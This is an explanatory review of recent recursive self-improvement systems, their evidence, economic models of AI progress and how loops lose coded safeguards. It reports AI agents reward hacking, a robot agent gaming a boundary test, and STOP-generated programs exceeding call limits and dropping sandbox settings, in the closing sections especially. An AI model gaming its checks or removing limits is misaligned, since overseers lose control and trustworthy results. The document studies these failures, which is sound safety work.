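The DGM's tasks and its self-improvement both required programming, but an agent that learned to write better poetry would not get better at rewriting its own code. *Hyperagents*, which Jenny Zhang and Jeff Clune of the DGM team first released with colleagues in March 2026, tries to remove the need for task skills and self-improvement skills to overlap.

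A hyperagent is a single program with two parts. The task agent does the task, and the meta agent, which is the improver, edits the program, including its own code. Initially, the task agent calls the base model once and returns the answer. The meta agent starts with a command line, a file editor and the results of earlier versions, and its only instruction is to modify any part of the code. The full system, DGM-H, keeps an archive and chooses parents much as the DGM did. The hyperagent cannot edit the base model, the tasks or the evaluator, and in the main experiments it could not edit the rule for choosing parents.

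On the Polyglot programming exercises, the extra freedom brought no clear advantage. DGM-H raised the score on the full benchmark from 8.4% to 26.7%, a gain similar to the DGM's. The team then ran DGM-H for 100 iterations on two other tasks at once: predicting whether a conference had accepted a paper, and writing reward functions to train a simulated four-legged robot. The table gives median scores on held-out tasks over five runs:

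| Version | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Full DGM-H | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Fixed meta agent | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| No archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| DGM with instructions that people adapted to these tasks | 0.590 | 0.348 |

Holding the improver fixed reduced the gain far more here than in the DGM, where a fixed improver still achieved nearly two-thirds of the gain. But the zero scores exaggerate the difference. Even guessing would get many accept-or-reject decisions right, so a zero almost certainly means the evaluator could not parse the answers. The team confirms that the starting agent's answers were in the wrong format. Much of the early gain therefore came from correcting the format, which the fixed meta agent usually failed to do.

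DGM-H's lead over the adapted DGM was not statistically significant. But DGM-H matched it without people having to write new instructions, so the editable improver saved human labour even if it did not raise the final score.

The meta agents developed ways to track their progress. One wrote a program that recorded every version's scores and calculated whether they were rising. Another kept notes on what had worked. It noted that version 55 was the most accurate paper reviewer but rejected too many papers, while version 64 was better balanced, and it planned to combine them.

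### The transfer test in mathematics grading

To test the improver more directly, the team used a task that was not part of these runs, in which a grader must give solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems the same marks as human experts. The team took one hyperagent from each of the five earlier runs, favouring those whose descendants had improved most. It froze the meta agents so they could not edit themselves, then gave each 50 iterations to produce a better grader. Their median gain was 0.630, while the original hyperagent gained nothing under the same conditions.

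Chen and colleagues did not count this as a swap test, because the task agent had moved along with the meta agent. The transferred task agent might have contained code that made a good grader easier to build. Their survey covers versions available on 17 October 2026. The version of *Hyperagents* dated 3 November includes an experiment that separates the two parts:

| Parts transferred | Median gain after 50 iterations | 95% interval |
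|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.0 | 0.0 to 0.130 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 | 0.0 to 0.560 |
| Meta agent only | 0.620 | 0.550 to 0.660 |
| Both | 0.630 | 0.540 to 0.630 |

When only the meta agent is transferred, the old and new improvers start from the same task agent and have the same number of iterations. In this swap test, the new improver performed clearly better. Most of the benefit cannot come from the task agent, although the wide interval suggests that it helped a great deal in at least one run.

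The gain is less impressive than it looks, because the starting grader also scored zero for giving answers in the wrong format. The transferred meta agents may have been better mainly at finding and fixing basic faults like this one. They had already run for up to 100 iterations on other tasks, and a full count of the compute would include those.

The team's claim that improvements can compound rests on a longer experiment in which the meta agents could keep editing themselves. After 200 iterations, runs that began with transferred hyperagents reached 0.640 and runs that began with the original reached 0.610, but the difference was not statistically significant. The transferred hyperagents' head start had almost disappeared, whereas compounding would have widened it. Their final score was also only slightly above the 0.630 that the frozen meta agents had reached in 50 iterations.

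The team also combined a transferred meta agent with ProofAutoGrader, a human-designed grader. After 200 iterations, the grader's accuracy on the full benchmark rose from 56.1% to 60.1%. As with the coding agents, the gain was much smaller when the starting system already worked well.

### AIDE²: improving a research agent on a fixed budget

AIDE², which Srikanth and colleagues at the company Weco AI introduced in September 2026, improves an agent that does AI research tasks. The agent receives working code and a score to raise, and tries one modification after another. An outer loop treats the agent's own code in the same way:

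1. The outer agent reads the earlier versions of the research agent and their grades, then rewrites the best one.
2. The new version works on a set of tasks. Each task has a fixed dollar budget that covers both its model calls and the cost of running its code. During the work it sees only a public score.
3. When the money runs out, it submits one solution for each task. The system scores the solutions on private data.
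4. The average private score is the new version's grade. If the grade is higher than the best so far, the new version becomes the one to rewrite next.

For *T* tasks, the grade is *g* = (1/*T*) Σ *r*ₜ, where *r*ₜ is the private score on task *t*, averaged over several attempts. Because the budget is fixed, an agent cannot raise its grade by using more resources on each task, as some of the DGM's agents may have done. The private data make it harder to select agents that merely exploit the public score.

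The tasks covered training models, writing algorithms for contest-style programming puzzles, and improving other agents' scaffolds. The research agents ran on Gemini 3 Flash, a relatively cheap model, because testing a new version cost much more than proposing it. The outer agent ran on the more capable Claude Opus 4.7.

In the main run, the outer agent made 99 proposals in 8 days. The system accepted seven, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. In two more complete runs, the system accepted two and four changes.

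The outer agent was a research agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. It stayed fixed throughout the main run while the agent it was improving got better. The outer agent itself scored 0.749, so about 60% of the rise was catching up with a design people had already produced. The starting agent was a stripped-down relative of that design, which probably made catching up easier.

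### How the discovered agent searched

The starting agent always tried to improve its highest-scoring solution, so nearly all its attempts could descend from one early idea. The final agent, AIDE₈₅, instead chooses among five broad strategies, such as cautious changes, aggressive rewrites or combining several models. It usually chooses with a standard rule called UCB1, which gives a bonus to strategies it has tried less often:

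priority = average score + √(2 ln *N*/*n*)

*N* is the total number of tries and *n* is the number for that strategy. Suppose one strategy has averaged 0.70 over 20 tries and another 0.55 over 4. Their priorities are about 1.26 and 1.81, so the agent tries the second. In 30% of steps it instead picks a strategy at random, favouring those that have produced the best single results. Every five steps, it also tries to improve the best solution so far under a different strategy, so that it can escape a dead end without discarding good work.

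AIDE₈₅ also spends less on each call to the model, so it can make more attempts within a fixed dollar budget. The starting agent puts its whole history into every prompt, while AIDE₈₅ uses a short summary of recent attempts. If at least 15% of its attempts have crashed, it also includes as many as three recurring error messages. By the end of a run, its prompts were about 7 times shorter than the starting agent's on one benchmark and about 50 times shorter on two others.

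Not every accepted change helped. AIDE₈₅ includes a rule meant to avoid choosing a solution that scored well by luck, but the rule cannot change the ranking and never altered a choice. Another change repaired one task's private scoring script, which had marked every test case as failed if any one crashed. Some of the rise in the grade may come from this repair rather than better research. Srikanth and colleagues say it is unclear which parts of the final agent matter.

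### Four held-out benchmarks

The team compared the discovered agents with the human-built one on four benchmarks that had not affected the run, covering programming-contest problems, machine-learning competitions, changes to real research code, and a physics-based weather model. AIDE₈₅ matched or beat the human-built agent on all four. On separate tasks, its rate of reward hacking was 32%, down from 55% for the starting agent.

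The weather task was unlike any in the selection set. AIDE₈₅ and AIDE₄₇ (the best version from the first half of the main run) both found the same kind of change to the model's numerical methods in all three runs. The starting agent and the human-built agent each found a comparable solution in at most one run. This is good evidence that the new search methods work on unfamiliar problems, although it comes from a single task.

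AIDE₄₇ beat the later AIDE₈₅ on the weather task and the machine-learning competitions, so performance on held-out tasks did not rise steadily.

Weco built the baseline agent, uses it in production, and ran the comparison itself, so it has an interest both in the agent looking strong and in the new loop beating it. The team reports that this human-built agent ranks among the strongest on one outside benchmark, which makes a deliberately weak baseline less likely.

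### The ignition test

All these results concern the research agent as a product of the loop. Srikanth and colleagues then had AIDE₄₇ run the outer loop to test whether it was also a better improver. They call this the ignition test, because progress would accelerate only if the discovered agents ran the loop better than the agent that discovered them.

One arm used AIDE₄₇ as the outer agent, and the other used the human-built agent. Both began by rewriting AIDE₄₇, and each ran three times for 50 steps. Their final scores were nearly equal, at 0.780 and 0.782. AIDE₄₇ got close to its final score after about 20 steps and the human-built agent after about 40, but the team considers three runs too few to establish a difference in speed or final performance.

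The test also had no arm in which the original research agent, AIDE₀, drove the loop. AIDE₀ may be a much worse improver than the human-built agent, in which case the loop produced a large improver gain just by reaching the human-built agent's level. But the result is no evidence that replacing the human-built agent would have led to faster progress in the longer term.

All the runs may also have been approaching a limit. The main run ended at 0.778, very close to the results of both arms of the ignition test. If Gemini 3 Flash or the selection tasks made it hard to score much higher, even a considerably better improver would finish at about the same grade.

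The team calls a decisive test "prohibitively costly" without giving a dollar figure, but a standard calculation shows the problem. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference *δ* between two averages, each arm needs about 16(*σ*/*δ*)² runs, where *σ* is the standard deviation between runs. Suppose *σ* is 0.01:

| True difference in final grade | Runs needed in both arms | Total running time |
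|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 32 | 128 days |
| 0.005 | 128 | 512 days |

These times assume the main run's pace of about four days per 50 steps. Running the loops in parallel would shorten the wait but not lower the cost. The team would also want to test each run's final agent on the held-out benchmarks, which would add to the cost.

### MetaRSI: rewriting the schedule of improvements

AIDE² changes only the scaffold. *MetaRSI / RSI2* describes a system that can also write training data and train the model on it. A new instruction or tool takes effect immediately but lengthens the prompt every time the model uses it. Training takes more compute at the start but no extra compute afterwards. The system can therefore add a technique to the scaffold, create examples from successful attempts, train the model on them, and delete the original instructions.

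The order matters because each change can make earlier data out of date. After changing its scaffold, the system must collect new data before training, since the old examples show how the previous version behaved. A scheduler chooses the order within such rules. It can also rewrite the instructions each method uses to diagnose faults and propose changes. After a complete sequence, a meta agent revises the scheduler's own instructions, for example if the scheduler has often started training with too little evidence. Nothing revises the meta agent, and no part of the system can edit the final test or the rule for releasing a new version.

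The model being improved plays every role in the loop, including scheduler and meta agent. No stronger model supplies ideas or judgments, which makes the results easier to interpret than many other low-compute results.

In the swap test described earlier, MetaRSI's updated improver added 7.2 points and the original added 4.9 on the same budget. An equal budget is harder to define here than in AIDE² because MetaRSI tracks tokens, running time, GPU use and evaluator calls as separate resources.

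The 2.3-point lead is direct evidence that the updated improver is better, but Chen and colleagues give only the two averages, not the variation between runs needed to judge how reliable the lead is. The comparison also covers only one starting system and two improvers, which is too few to show compounding. The experiments used programming and science questions with fixed answers, so they don't show whether the updated improver would help with open-ended research.

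### The Red Queen Gödel Machine: replacing the evaluator

Most improvement loops (69% of the 45 systems surveyed in *MetaRSI / RSI2*) depend on tasks that a computer can grade. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) tried to extend these loops to tasks such as writing papers by evolving the evaluators as well. The name comes from the Red Queen hypothesis in biology, the idea that species must keep adapting because their competitors do.

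The system builds on Hyperagents and the HGM, so its meta agent is also editable. It divides the search into periods. During each period, one frozen evaluator judges all the agents' work, while the system develops candidate replacements for it and tests them against a fixed set of human or objective judgments. At the end of the period, the best candidate takes over if it beats the current evaluator on that set. The system then deletes every score that depended on the old evaluator, because scores from different evaluators are not comparable.

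The system compares evaluators by a cautious estimate of accuracy, to avoid promoting one that was merely lucky. The estimate is the 5th percentile of the plausible range, given the number of right and wrong judgments so far. An evaluator that is right in 9 of 10 cases gets about 0.64, and one that is right in 40 of 50 gets about 0.69, so the second ranks higher despite its lower success rate. The fixed set also limits how much accuracy can be lost through a mistaken replacement. If every estimate is within 3 percentage points of the truth and the system picks the evaluator with the highest estimate, the new evaluator can be at most 6 points less accurate than the old one.

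On DeepSWE, a programming benchmark that already has reliable tests, the evolved evaluator's code reviews gave the search additional guidance. The resulting agent solved 82.1% of held-out tasks with GPT-6 Astra at its low reasoning setting. The agent from a search with fixed evaluators solved 75.0%, and GPT-6 Astra with an ordinary scaffold solved 68.8%. After equal spending on model calls, the two searches produced similarly good agents, but the one with evolving evaluators kept improving after the other stopped. The evolved scaffold's advantage over the ordinary one shrank from 13.3 percentage points at the low reasoning setting to 2.7 at the high setting.

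Results are harder to judge where no outside test exists. The share of AI-written papers that a panel of AI reviewers accepted rose from 21.8% to 40.5%, but Chen and colleagues point out that the panel included a reviewer from the system itself. When they removed the system's own grader from the panel in a similar experiment with mathematical proofs, the evolved proof-writer no longer beat a human-designed one (4.03 against 4.08).

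Iacob and colleagues compared evolving evaluators with fixed ones over whole searches. They ran no swap test, so the 7.1-point advantage on DeepSWE is a product gain that may come from better feedback, a better improver or both. These contributions are especially hard to separate because at least 83% of the accepted changes in the two programming experiments altered code shared by the programmer and the reviewer.

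### Other same-start tests and repeated results

Chen and colleagues found 26 studies that claimed a better improver. Of these, 23 reported a relevant comparison, and the new method did better in 22. Only four studies gave an earlier and a later improver identical starting systems and matched budgets: MetaRSI, STOP, Sivia (which learns how to update an agent's skills) and MASS (in which one model acts as agent, evaluator and optimizer). Another three used identical starting systems but didn't state that the budgets matched. One of these, RSIFlow, tested the meta agents from five successive rounds on the same task agent.

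The table brings these tests together with those of DGM-H and AIDE²:

| System | Improvers compared | Budget | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| STOP | Seed and self-improved | Matched | Later better with GPT-4, but not with GPT-3.5 or Mixtral |
| DGM-H | Original and transferred meta agents | 50 iterations each | Gains of 0.0 and 0.620 |
| AIDE² | Human-built and discovered agents | 50 steps each | Final grades of 0.782 and 0.780 |
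| MetaRSI | Original and updated | Matched | Gains of 4.9 and 7.2 points |
| Sivia | Original and learned | Matched | Later better |
| MASS | First model and its successor | Matched | Later better |
| RSIFlow | Five successive meta agents | Not stated as matched | Later better |

Improver gains are therefore real in at least some settings, but the tests differ too much to average meaningfully, and several have weaknesses. In MASS, for example, AI judges reported gains, but results on two benchmarks with executable tests stayed flat. RSIFlow comes closest to testing whether gains compound, because it follows the improver over several rounds. However, its budgets were not matched, so a later meta agent might do better simply by using more computation.

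Of the 90 studies that call their own system recursively self-improving, only 20 ran the whole loop at least twice and tested the results on something other than the development tasks.

A separate group, Iacob and colleagues, found some support for the Hyperagents results on robot rewards. They adapted the system to a different base model and search method, and gradually made the training task harder. Their agents averaged 0.365 on the held-out jumping task, close to the original median of 0.372, at about a quarter of the cost. This supports the product gain, but the group did not repeat the transfer test that provides the evidence for a better improver.

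## Did any attempt compound without more compute?

None of the attempts described so far has shown compounding on a fixed compute budget, which would mean that the improver's lead over the original keeps growing from round to round. The table shows how far the main attempts got. It omits the Gödel machine because nobody has reported running a complete one. The budgets show only rough scale, since they are in different units and exclude the pretraining of models the attempts took from elsewhere.

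| Attempt | What changed | Main gain | Budget | Held-out test | Improver gain | Compounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurisko | Heuristics | Won two fleet tournaments | 1,300 processor-hours on the game | New rules in 1982 | Plausible, no swap test | Not tested |
| Learned optimizers that trained one another | Optimizers, which trained their successors | Beat a tuned Adam | Up to 120 million core-hours | No, same kinds of task | Likely, no swap test | Progress sped up, but VeLO later failed to train a copy of itself |
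| Lion | Optimizer | Up to 5 times less compute for image classifiers | 3,000 TPU-days | Larger tasks | None, fixed search | No |
| STOP | Program that rewrites programs | Beat the seed on five new tasks | About 3,000 GPT-4 calls a round | Yes | With GPT-4 only | Not tested |
| R-Zero | Model weights | 42.6 to 49.1 in mathematics | Three training rounds on a small model | Yes | Not isolated | Fourth round lowered the score |
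| Autoresearch | Training code | 11% less training time | About two days | Larger model | None, fixed agent | No |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Agent's scaffold | 20% to 50% on SWE-bench | $22,000 | A second benchmark | Suggestive, no swap test | Not tested |
| DGM-H | Scaffold, including the improver | 0 to 0.71 in paper review | 100 iterations | Yes | Yes, 0.630 against 0.0 (0.620 when only the improver was transferred) | Lead nearly gone after 200 iterations |
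| AIDE² | Research agent's scaffold | Grade of 0.703 to 0.778 | 8 days | Four benchmarks | Inconclusive | Not shown |
| MetaRSI | Scaffold, weights and improver | 7.2 points with the new improver | Equal for both improvers | Yes | Yes, 7.2 against 4.9 | Not tested, and gains shrank each round |

DGM-H and MetaRSI have the best evidence that an improver got better at improving, but a single swap test cannot show whether the improver's lead is growing. The learned optimizers are the only attempt in which progress clearly sped up as the improvers got better, and they used far too much hardware to count as low-compute.

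### How often studies test what they claim

The survey by Chen and colleagues suggests that these gaps are typical. They searched the preprint server arXiv for papers with "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant in the title or abstract. They found 173 posted by 17 October 2026, 106 of them since the start of September. In 114 of the 173, researchers had run an improvement loop and evaluated the result, and in 90 of those they called their own system recursively self-improving.

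| Evidence reported | Share of the 90 studies |
|---|---|
| Test on tasks never used to select changes | 60% |
| Comparison with a baseline on the same budget | 37% |
| Two or more full reruns, each tested outside the loop | 22% |
| Control with useless or random feedback | 19% |

Reruns are expensive when each one trains models or runs thousands of agent tasks, which probably explains why 73% of the studies reported a single run or did not state the number. Cost is a weaker explanation for why only 4 of the 26 studies that claimed a better improver ran a matched swap test. Of those 26, 23 had already paid for some comparison involving the improver, but most of the 23 chose a design that tested something else.

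The survey has its own weaknesses. An AI assistant read every paper and proposed the codes, and no person checked most of them individually. A human coder independently assessed a random sample of 30 studies and disagreed with the assistant on 177 items. Chen and colleagues used these disagreements to clarify their rules and had the assistant recode the affected items in every study. A third reader, who did not know which codes were whose, then settled the original disagreements and sided with the human on 174 of them.

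The remaining errors probably make the field look better than it is. In the human-checked sample, 41% of studies tested on tasks not used for selection, compared with 64% of the other studies. The swap-test count is more reliable, since an independent coder reviewed every study that claimed a better improver. But the search missed research that doesn't use the phrase, and researchers may have run tests that their papers don't mention. As a partial check, Chen and colleagues examined 20 well-known works, most of them outside their search. Eight claimed a better improver, and only STOP ran a matched swap test.

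### What 99 worthless proposals would produce

The loop of 99 useless changes described earlier accepts about four of them purely by luck. Because the starting system and all the proposals are equally good, the second system scored has a 1 in 2 chance of being the best so far, the third a 1 in 3 chance, and so on. The expected number of acceptances is therefore

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2.

With 1,000 proposals it is 6.5. More searching produces more false progress, and the chart of best scores never goes down.

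Srikanth and colleagues ran AIDE² three times and accepted seven, two and four changes, an average of 4.3. If every proposal had been worthless, the loop would still have accepted seven or more in about 11% of runs and two or fewer in about 19%. The counts could therefore be pure luck. They could also come from a very useful loop, because a large early improvement raises the threshold for later changes, so fewer of them pass.

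The size of the rise doesn't rule out selection on random errors either. The grade in the main run rose by 0.075, and errors with a standard deviation of 0.03 would be enough to produce that by selection alone. This calculation assumes independent errors, but AIDE² graded every version on the same tasks, which would tend to make errors similar and false acceptances rarer. Some of its proposals also crashed before receiving a grade, leaving fewer to select from.

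Held-out tests can separate these explanations because luck in the selection scores does not carry over to tasks not used for selection. The final agent from the main run beat the starting agent on all four outside benchmarks, so at least some of the accepted changes were real improvements. Srikanth and colleagues report these tests only for that run, which had seven acceptances. The other two runs show that the loop can accept changes again, which we would expect anyway.

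Chen and colleagues also cite direct evidence of the selection effect. In the Athanor project, researchers retested 23 top-scoring candidates. In 19 cases, the first score was higher than the average of the later ones, whereas an unbiased score would be higher only about half the time. REUSE, another group's method for accepting changes, accounts for such lucky scores. In that group's experiments, up to 20.7% of the changes accepted by existing methods were not real improvements, compared with none of those accepted by REUSE.

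### Why a single run cannot show a better improver

Held-out tests show that the product improved, but not why. A later improver can seem better than an earlier one only because the system it worked on had easier repairs left.

Collecting more runs of the same kind does not solve this. In a grid with a row for each version of the system and a column for each version of the improver, an ordinary loop fills in only the cells where an improver is paired with the system it developed with. Chen and colleagues prove that if the state of the system determines which improver it has, any amount of such data fits equally well with the improver having no effect. To tell whether it has one, researchers have to fill in another cell, either with a swap test or by assigning improvers to systems at random.

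Even a comparison that looks like a swap test can fail to show that a later version is better at research. In SwarmRSI, a later version started new tasks with research notes from earlier work, and these contained parts of solutions. Those parts alone may explain why it did better.

### Gains that stayed inside the loop

In 24 of the 114 studies, researchers reported at least one case in which progress inside a loop carried over only partly, or not at all, to an outside test. The true number could be much higher, because most of the studies don't report scores from both the loop and an outside test in a way that allows comparison.

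The 123-round robotics loop failed despite careful checks. It accepted a new skill only after replays, trials in fresh scenes and a held-out task. But the test for reaching an object used a spherical boundary around the object, and the agent learned to stop exactly on that boundary. The robot kept passing the test but never completed the target task. Fresh scenes could not expose the fault because every scene used the same definition of success.

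The RRSI project compared several ways of evolving an agent's scaffold, with and without restrictions meant to prevent overfitting to the search tasks. The version without restrictions had the highest score on those tasks, 92.8, but averaged 40.3 on unfamiliar tasks, within a point of the unevolved scaffold. Choosing by search score alone would therefore have selected a version whose gains barely carried over to new tasks.

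Other loops make real gains at first, but the gains soon shrink or reverse. ECG-RSI, which improves a model that reads heart recordings, gained 13.07 points on seven outside benchmarks in its first round, 3.01 in the second and 0.38 in the third, when three of the seven benchmarks got worse. Over the same three rounds, the error rate on the loop's own feedback data fell from 39.6% to 21.3%. DataFoundry, a loop that produces training data, did best after two rounds. A third round lowered its score on financial tasks from 66.1 to 58.3.

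These plateaus show that a few more rounds on the same tasks and base model often add little, so a fixed budget may go further on a new source of feedback. They don't prove that the improvers stopped getting better.

### A model of software progress on fixed hardware

The loops above are small, and the same question applies to AI research as a whole. Could better software keep speeding up progress if computing power stayed the same? METR (2026) published a note in July introducing an economic model of this, which two of its researchers had built with seven other economists. In the version that Cunningham and colleagues released in September, three relationships form a loop:

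1. Research effort improves algorithms, so training needs less compute to reach a given level of ability.
2. Better algorithms make models more capable.
3. More capable models add to research effort.

The strength of each relationship is an elasticity, the percentage change in the result for a 1% change in the cause. In the model, the first elasticity is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, which allows for ideas becoming harder to find. The strength of the loop is the product of the three elasticities. With staff and hardware held constant, progress accelerates if the product is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

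The estimates given earlier, a 15% rise in research productivity needed for each point of model ability and about 9% achieved, imply a strength of roughly 0.6. For a worked case, suppose that efficiency doubles for the first time in 12 months, and that without AI's help each doubling would take twice as long as the last. With staff and hardware fixed, the doublings take:

| Strength of the loop | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
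|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no help from AI) | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months |
| 0.6 | 12 months | 15.8 months | 20.9 months | 27.6 months |
| 1.0 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 1.2 | 12 months | 10.4 months | 9.1 months | 7.9 months |

At 0.6, AI cuts the time for four doublings from 15 years to a little over six, but progress still slows. At 1.2, the doublings get so short that efficiency in the model becomes infinite in under eight years. Something the model leaves out would have to prevent that.

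A feedback loop below the threshold also multiplies the effect of any growing input. If staff and research computing grow at a steady rate, a feedback strength of 0.6 makes algorithms improve 1/(1 − 0.6), or 2.5, times as fast as they would without feedback. A developer whose inputs stay flat has no growth to multiply. Feedback of this strength therefore helps developers with expanding hardware more than those short of chips.

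The estimate of 0.6 is very uncertain. Published figures for improvements across the whole of training range from 3.5-fold to 10-fold a year. If research effort triples every year, the lower figure gives a first elasticity of ln 3.5/ln 3, or 1.1, and the higher figure gives ln 10/ln 3, or 2.1. Using the higher figure instead of the lower would raise the estimated strength from 0.6 to 1.1. Even if 0.6 is right, the threshold could be close, because the effect of AI on research seems to be rising.

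### Innovations that pay off only at scale

In the model, an algorithmic improvement is equally useful on any amount of hardware. A newsletter post from the research group Epoch AI questions this assumption. Its author guesses that software progress cuts the compute needed for a given ability about tenfold a year, with a plausible range of 2-fold to 50-fold. At the tenfold rate, the gain over the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 would be a millionfold, although the two have fairly similar designs.

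One explanation is that a few innovations save more compute as models grow. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compared the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the older LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient with 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations for training, and 26 times with 3 × 10¹⁶. At that rate, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the advantage by about 2.6. Extending the trend to 10²³ operations, roughly the frontier in 2024, and adding other innovations gives a more than 20,000-fold gain in efficiency. Most of it comes from the transformer and from a better balance between model size and the amount of training data.

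If this is right, a few old discoveries that become more useful as hardware grows account for much of what looks like a stream of new ones. Progress in software would then slow when training compute stopped growing, no matter how many AI researchers were working. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that pretraining algorithms improved 2.5-fold a year at the frontier but only 1.5-fold at small scale. At those rates, a frontier developer would cut the compute it needed by a factor of 98 over five years, compared with about 8 for a small-scale developer.

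However, the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ operations, so the figure for frontier models depends on extending the trend by five orders of magnitude. The post also cites a year in which models improved greatly with little growth in training compute. Its author thinks better data explains that more easily than scale does. Developers now filter their training text heavily and add text written by other models. DistilBERT, an early example of training one model on another's output, kept 97% of the original's ability with 3% of its training compute. A developer with few chips can use this method, but only after someone has paid to train the larger model.

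### Can more researchers replace more experiments?

AI researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. If AI supplies abundant research labour while experiments stay fixed, the benefit depends on how well one can replace the other. The table shows total research output as a multiple of its starting level, giving labour and experiments equal weight:

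| How easily labour replaces experiments | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly | 5.5 | 50.5 | None |
| Moderately (elasticity of substitution of 1) | 3.2 | 10 | None |
| Poorly (elasticity of substitution of 0.5) | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |

In the last row, a laboratory with unlimited AI researchers could at most double its output without more chips. It is unclear which row is closest to reality. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to find out using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They fitted two versions of the model, and Cunningham and colleagues consider the findings inconclusive.

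Labour has the best chance of replacing hardware when experiments need little compute, because a clever agent can learn from many of them. But loops that run such experiments also improve with scale. *Recursive Self-Improvement*, an overview of recent systems, reports that the company Prime Intellect extended Karpathy's autoresearch loop from about 700 experiments to 10,000 and beat the human baseline.

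Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, expects self-improvement to hit limits even where chips are plentiful. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, he argues that thousands of copies of similar models will tend to propose the same ideas and wait for the same few people to direct them. He illustrates this with Amdahl's law, which gives the speed-up from *n* parallel workers as 1/(*s* + (1 − *s*)/*n*), where *s* is the share of the work that must happen in sequence. If that share is 10%, ten agents speed up the work 5.3 times and 10,000 agents only 10 times. Lambert also doubts that skill at lowering one test score will carry over to building a leading model, which involves balancing many goals.

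In early 2026, Lambert expected progress to look more linear than exponential. METR later estimated that Anthropic's pace of improvement had roughly doubled, which counts against his prediction, though Anthropic's computing power was also growing. His point about the share of the work that must be done in sequence is harder to dismiss, but that share may shrink as agents direct more of the work.

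Progress can also come in a burst that ends when AI can improve only part of the work. Suppose two parts of training use equal amounts of compute and AI can improve only one. Cutting that part's compute to a tenth reduces the total by a factor of 1.8, and eliminating it reduces the total by a factor of 2. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an agent that optimizes an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. The robot quickly clears the low branches, and its early harvest is a poor guide to how much it can reach later.

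METR finds none of the evidence for these bottlenecks overwhelming and says it cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. That seems fair, because each bottleneck has a clear mechanism but nobody has measured how much it limits progress at today's laboratories.

### What a developer with few chips could gain

If software progress can sustain its own acceleration, a small developer could in principle start the process on the hardware it has, but it might not catch up. Burtsev shows that extra compute can speed up progress without changing whether gains amplify, so a rival with more chips would move through the same process faster. Even at equal speed, a fixed delay would leave the developer more doublings behind over time. In the worked case with a strength of 1.2, a developer 12 months behind starts one doubling behind. Once doublings take about eight months, the same delay amounts to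 one and a half doublings.

Faster progress across the industry could also leave small developers worse off. Sunehag counts an improvement as recursive only if the successor can make a comparable further improvement with less work. Advances can come faster without meeting this standard if companies increase the machine work they put into research by more than enough to offset the growing amount of work each advance takes. A developer that cannot buy the extra machine work also needs more work for each advance, but its progress does not speed up.

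If compute is the bottleneck, a small developer's own self-improvement loop will yield less and less, and its best gains will come from using other people's work. It can adopt published algorithms, copy better scaffolds and, where the law and licences allow, train on the outputs of larger models. Some of these methods will save less compute on its hardware than at the frontier, but the developer avoids most of the cost of finding them.

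In Burtsev's model, such borrowing could let gains compound across the field even if no laboratory could sustain them alone. Suppose that at each of two laboratories, every unit of progress leads to 0.7 units of further progress, after allowing for the rising difficulty of research. Alone, each laboratory's gains would die away. If each also gets 0.4 units from every unit the other makes, the combined figure is 1.1, and the pair's gains grow. Publishing and copying would then be part of the loop, and leading companies could stop it by keeping their methods secret.

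## What happens to tests, limits and safeguards written in code

A self-improvement loop can weaken its own safeguards even if its gains soon level off. Many of the systems described so far started with limits written in ordinary code or prompts, such as a cap on model calls or a sandbox, which keeps a program from affecting the rest of the computer. If the loop can edit a limit, later versions may not contain it.

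*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that a safeguard in the Darwin Gödel Machine's scaffold has the same status as any other code. A loop that generates many versions and keeps the best scorers will drop a safeguard if versions without it score higher, even if no agent decides to remove it.

Suppose an agent scores 60 with a safety check that lowers its score by 2 points. If 1 in 100 proposed edits deletes the check and changes nothing else, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 proposals will do so. That version scores 62, so the loop keeps it unless it has already found something better. A check that doesn't affect the score can still be lost by accident, because removing it doesn't lower the score. If each accepted rewrite has a 1% chance of dropping such a check, there is a 40% chance that it will be gone after 50 rewrites.

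A system can also game its evaluator with every safeguard in place. Later versions inherit code that games a test or lacks a safeguard. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) notes that selection and inheritance already operate in many systems that never change their improver.

### Limits that disappeared during rewriting

All of these problems appeared in STOP, the 2023 system in which GPT-4 rewrote the program that called it. When Zelikman and colleagues limited the number of model calls but did not strictly enforce the limits, most early programs stayed within them. Programs that exceeded the limits performed better, however, so the loop selected those. Rewrites also often left out limits written into the starting program, for the sake of "simplification". In another case, a flaw in the scoring formula gave a program an accuracy of more than 1,000%.

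The team then measured how often a model would drop a sandbox setting. Each model wrote 10,000 independent revisions of the starting improver, and another 10,000 from a version that included a warning not to change the setting. A simple text search looked for code that would run outside the sandbox. The table gives the share of such revisions, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Starting improver | Revisions by GPT-4 | Revisions by GPT-3.5 |
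|---|---|---|
| No warning | 0.42% (0.31–0.57%) | 0.12% (0.07–0.21%) |
| Warning included | 0.46% (0.35–0.61%) | 0.17% (0.11–0.27%) |

The rates were slightly higher with a warning, but the difference was not statistically significant, so the experiment does not show that the warning helped or hurt. The models' comments described the change as a way to improve efficiency, and none mentioned a harmful purpose.

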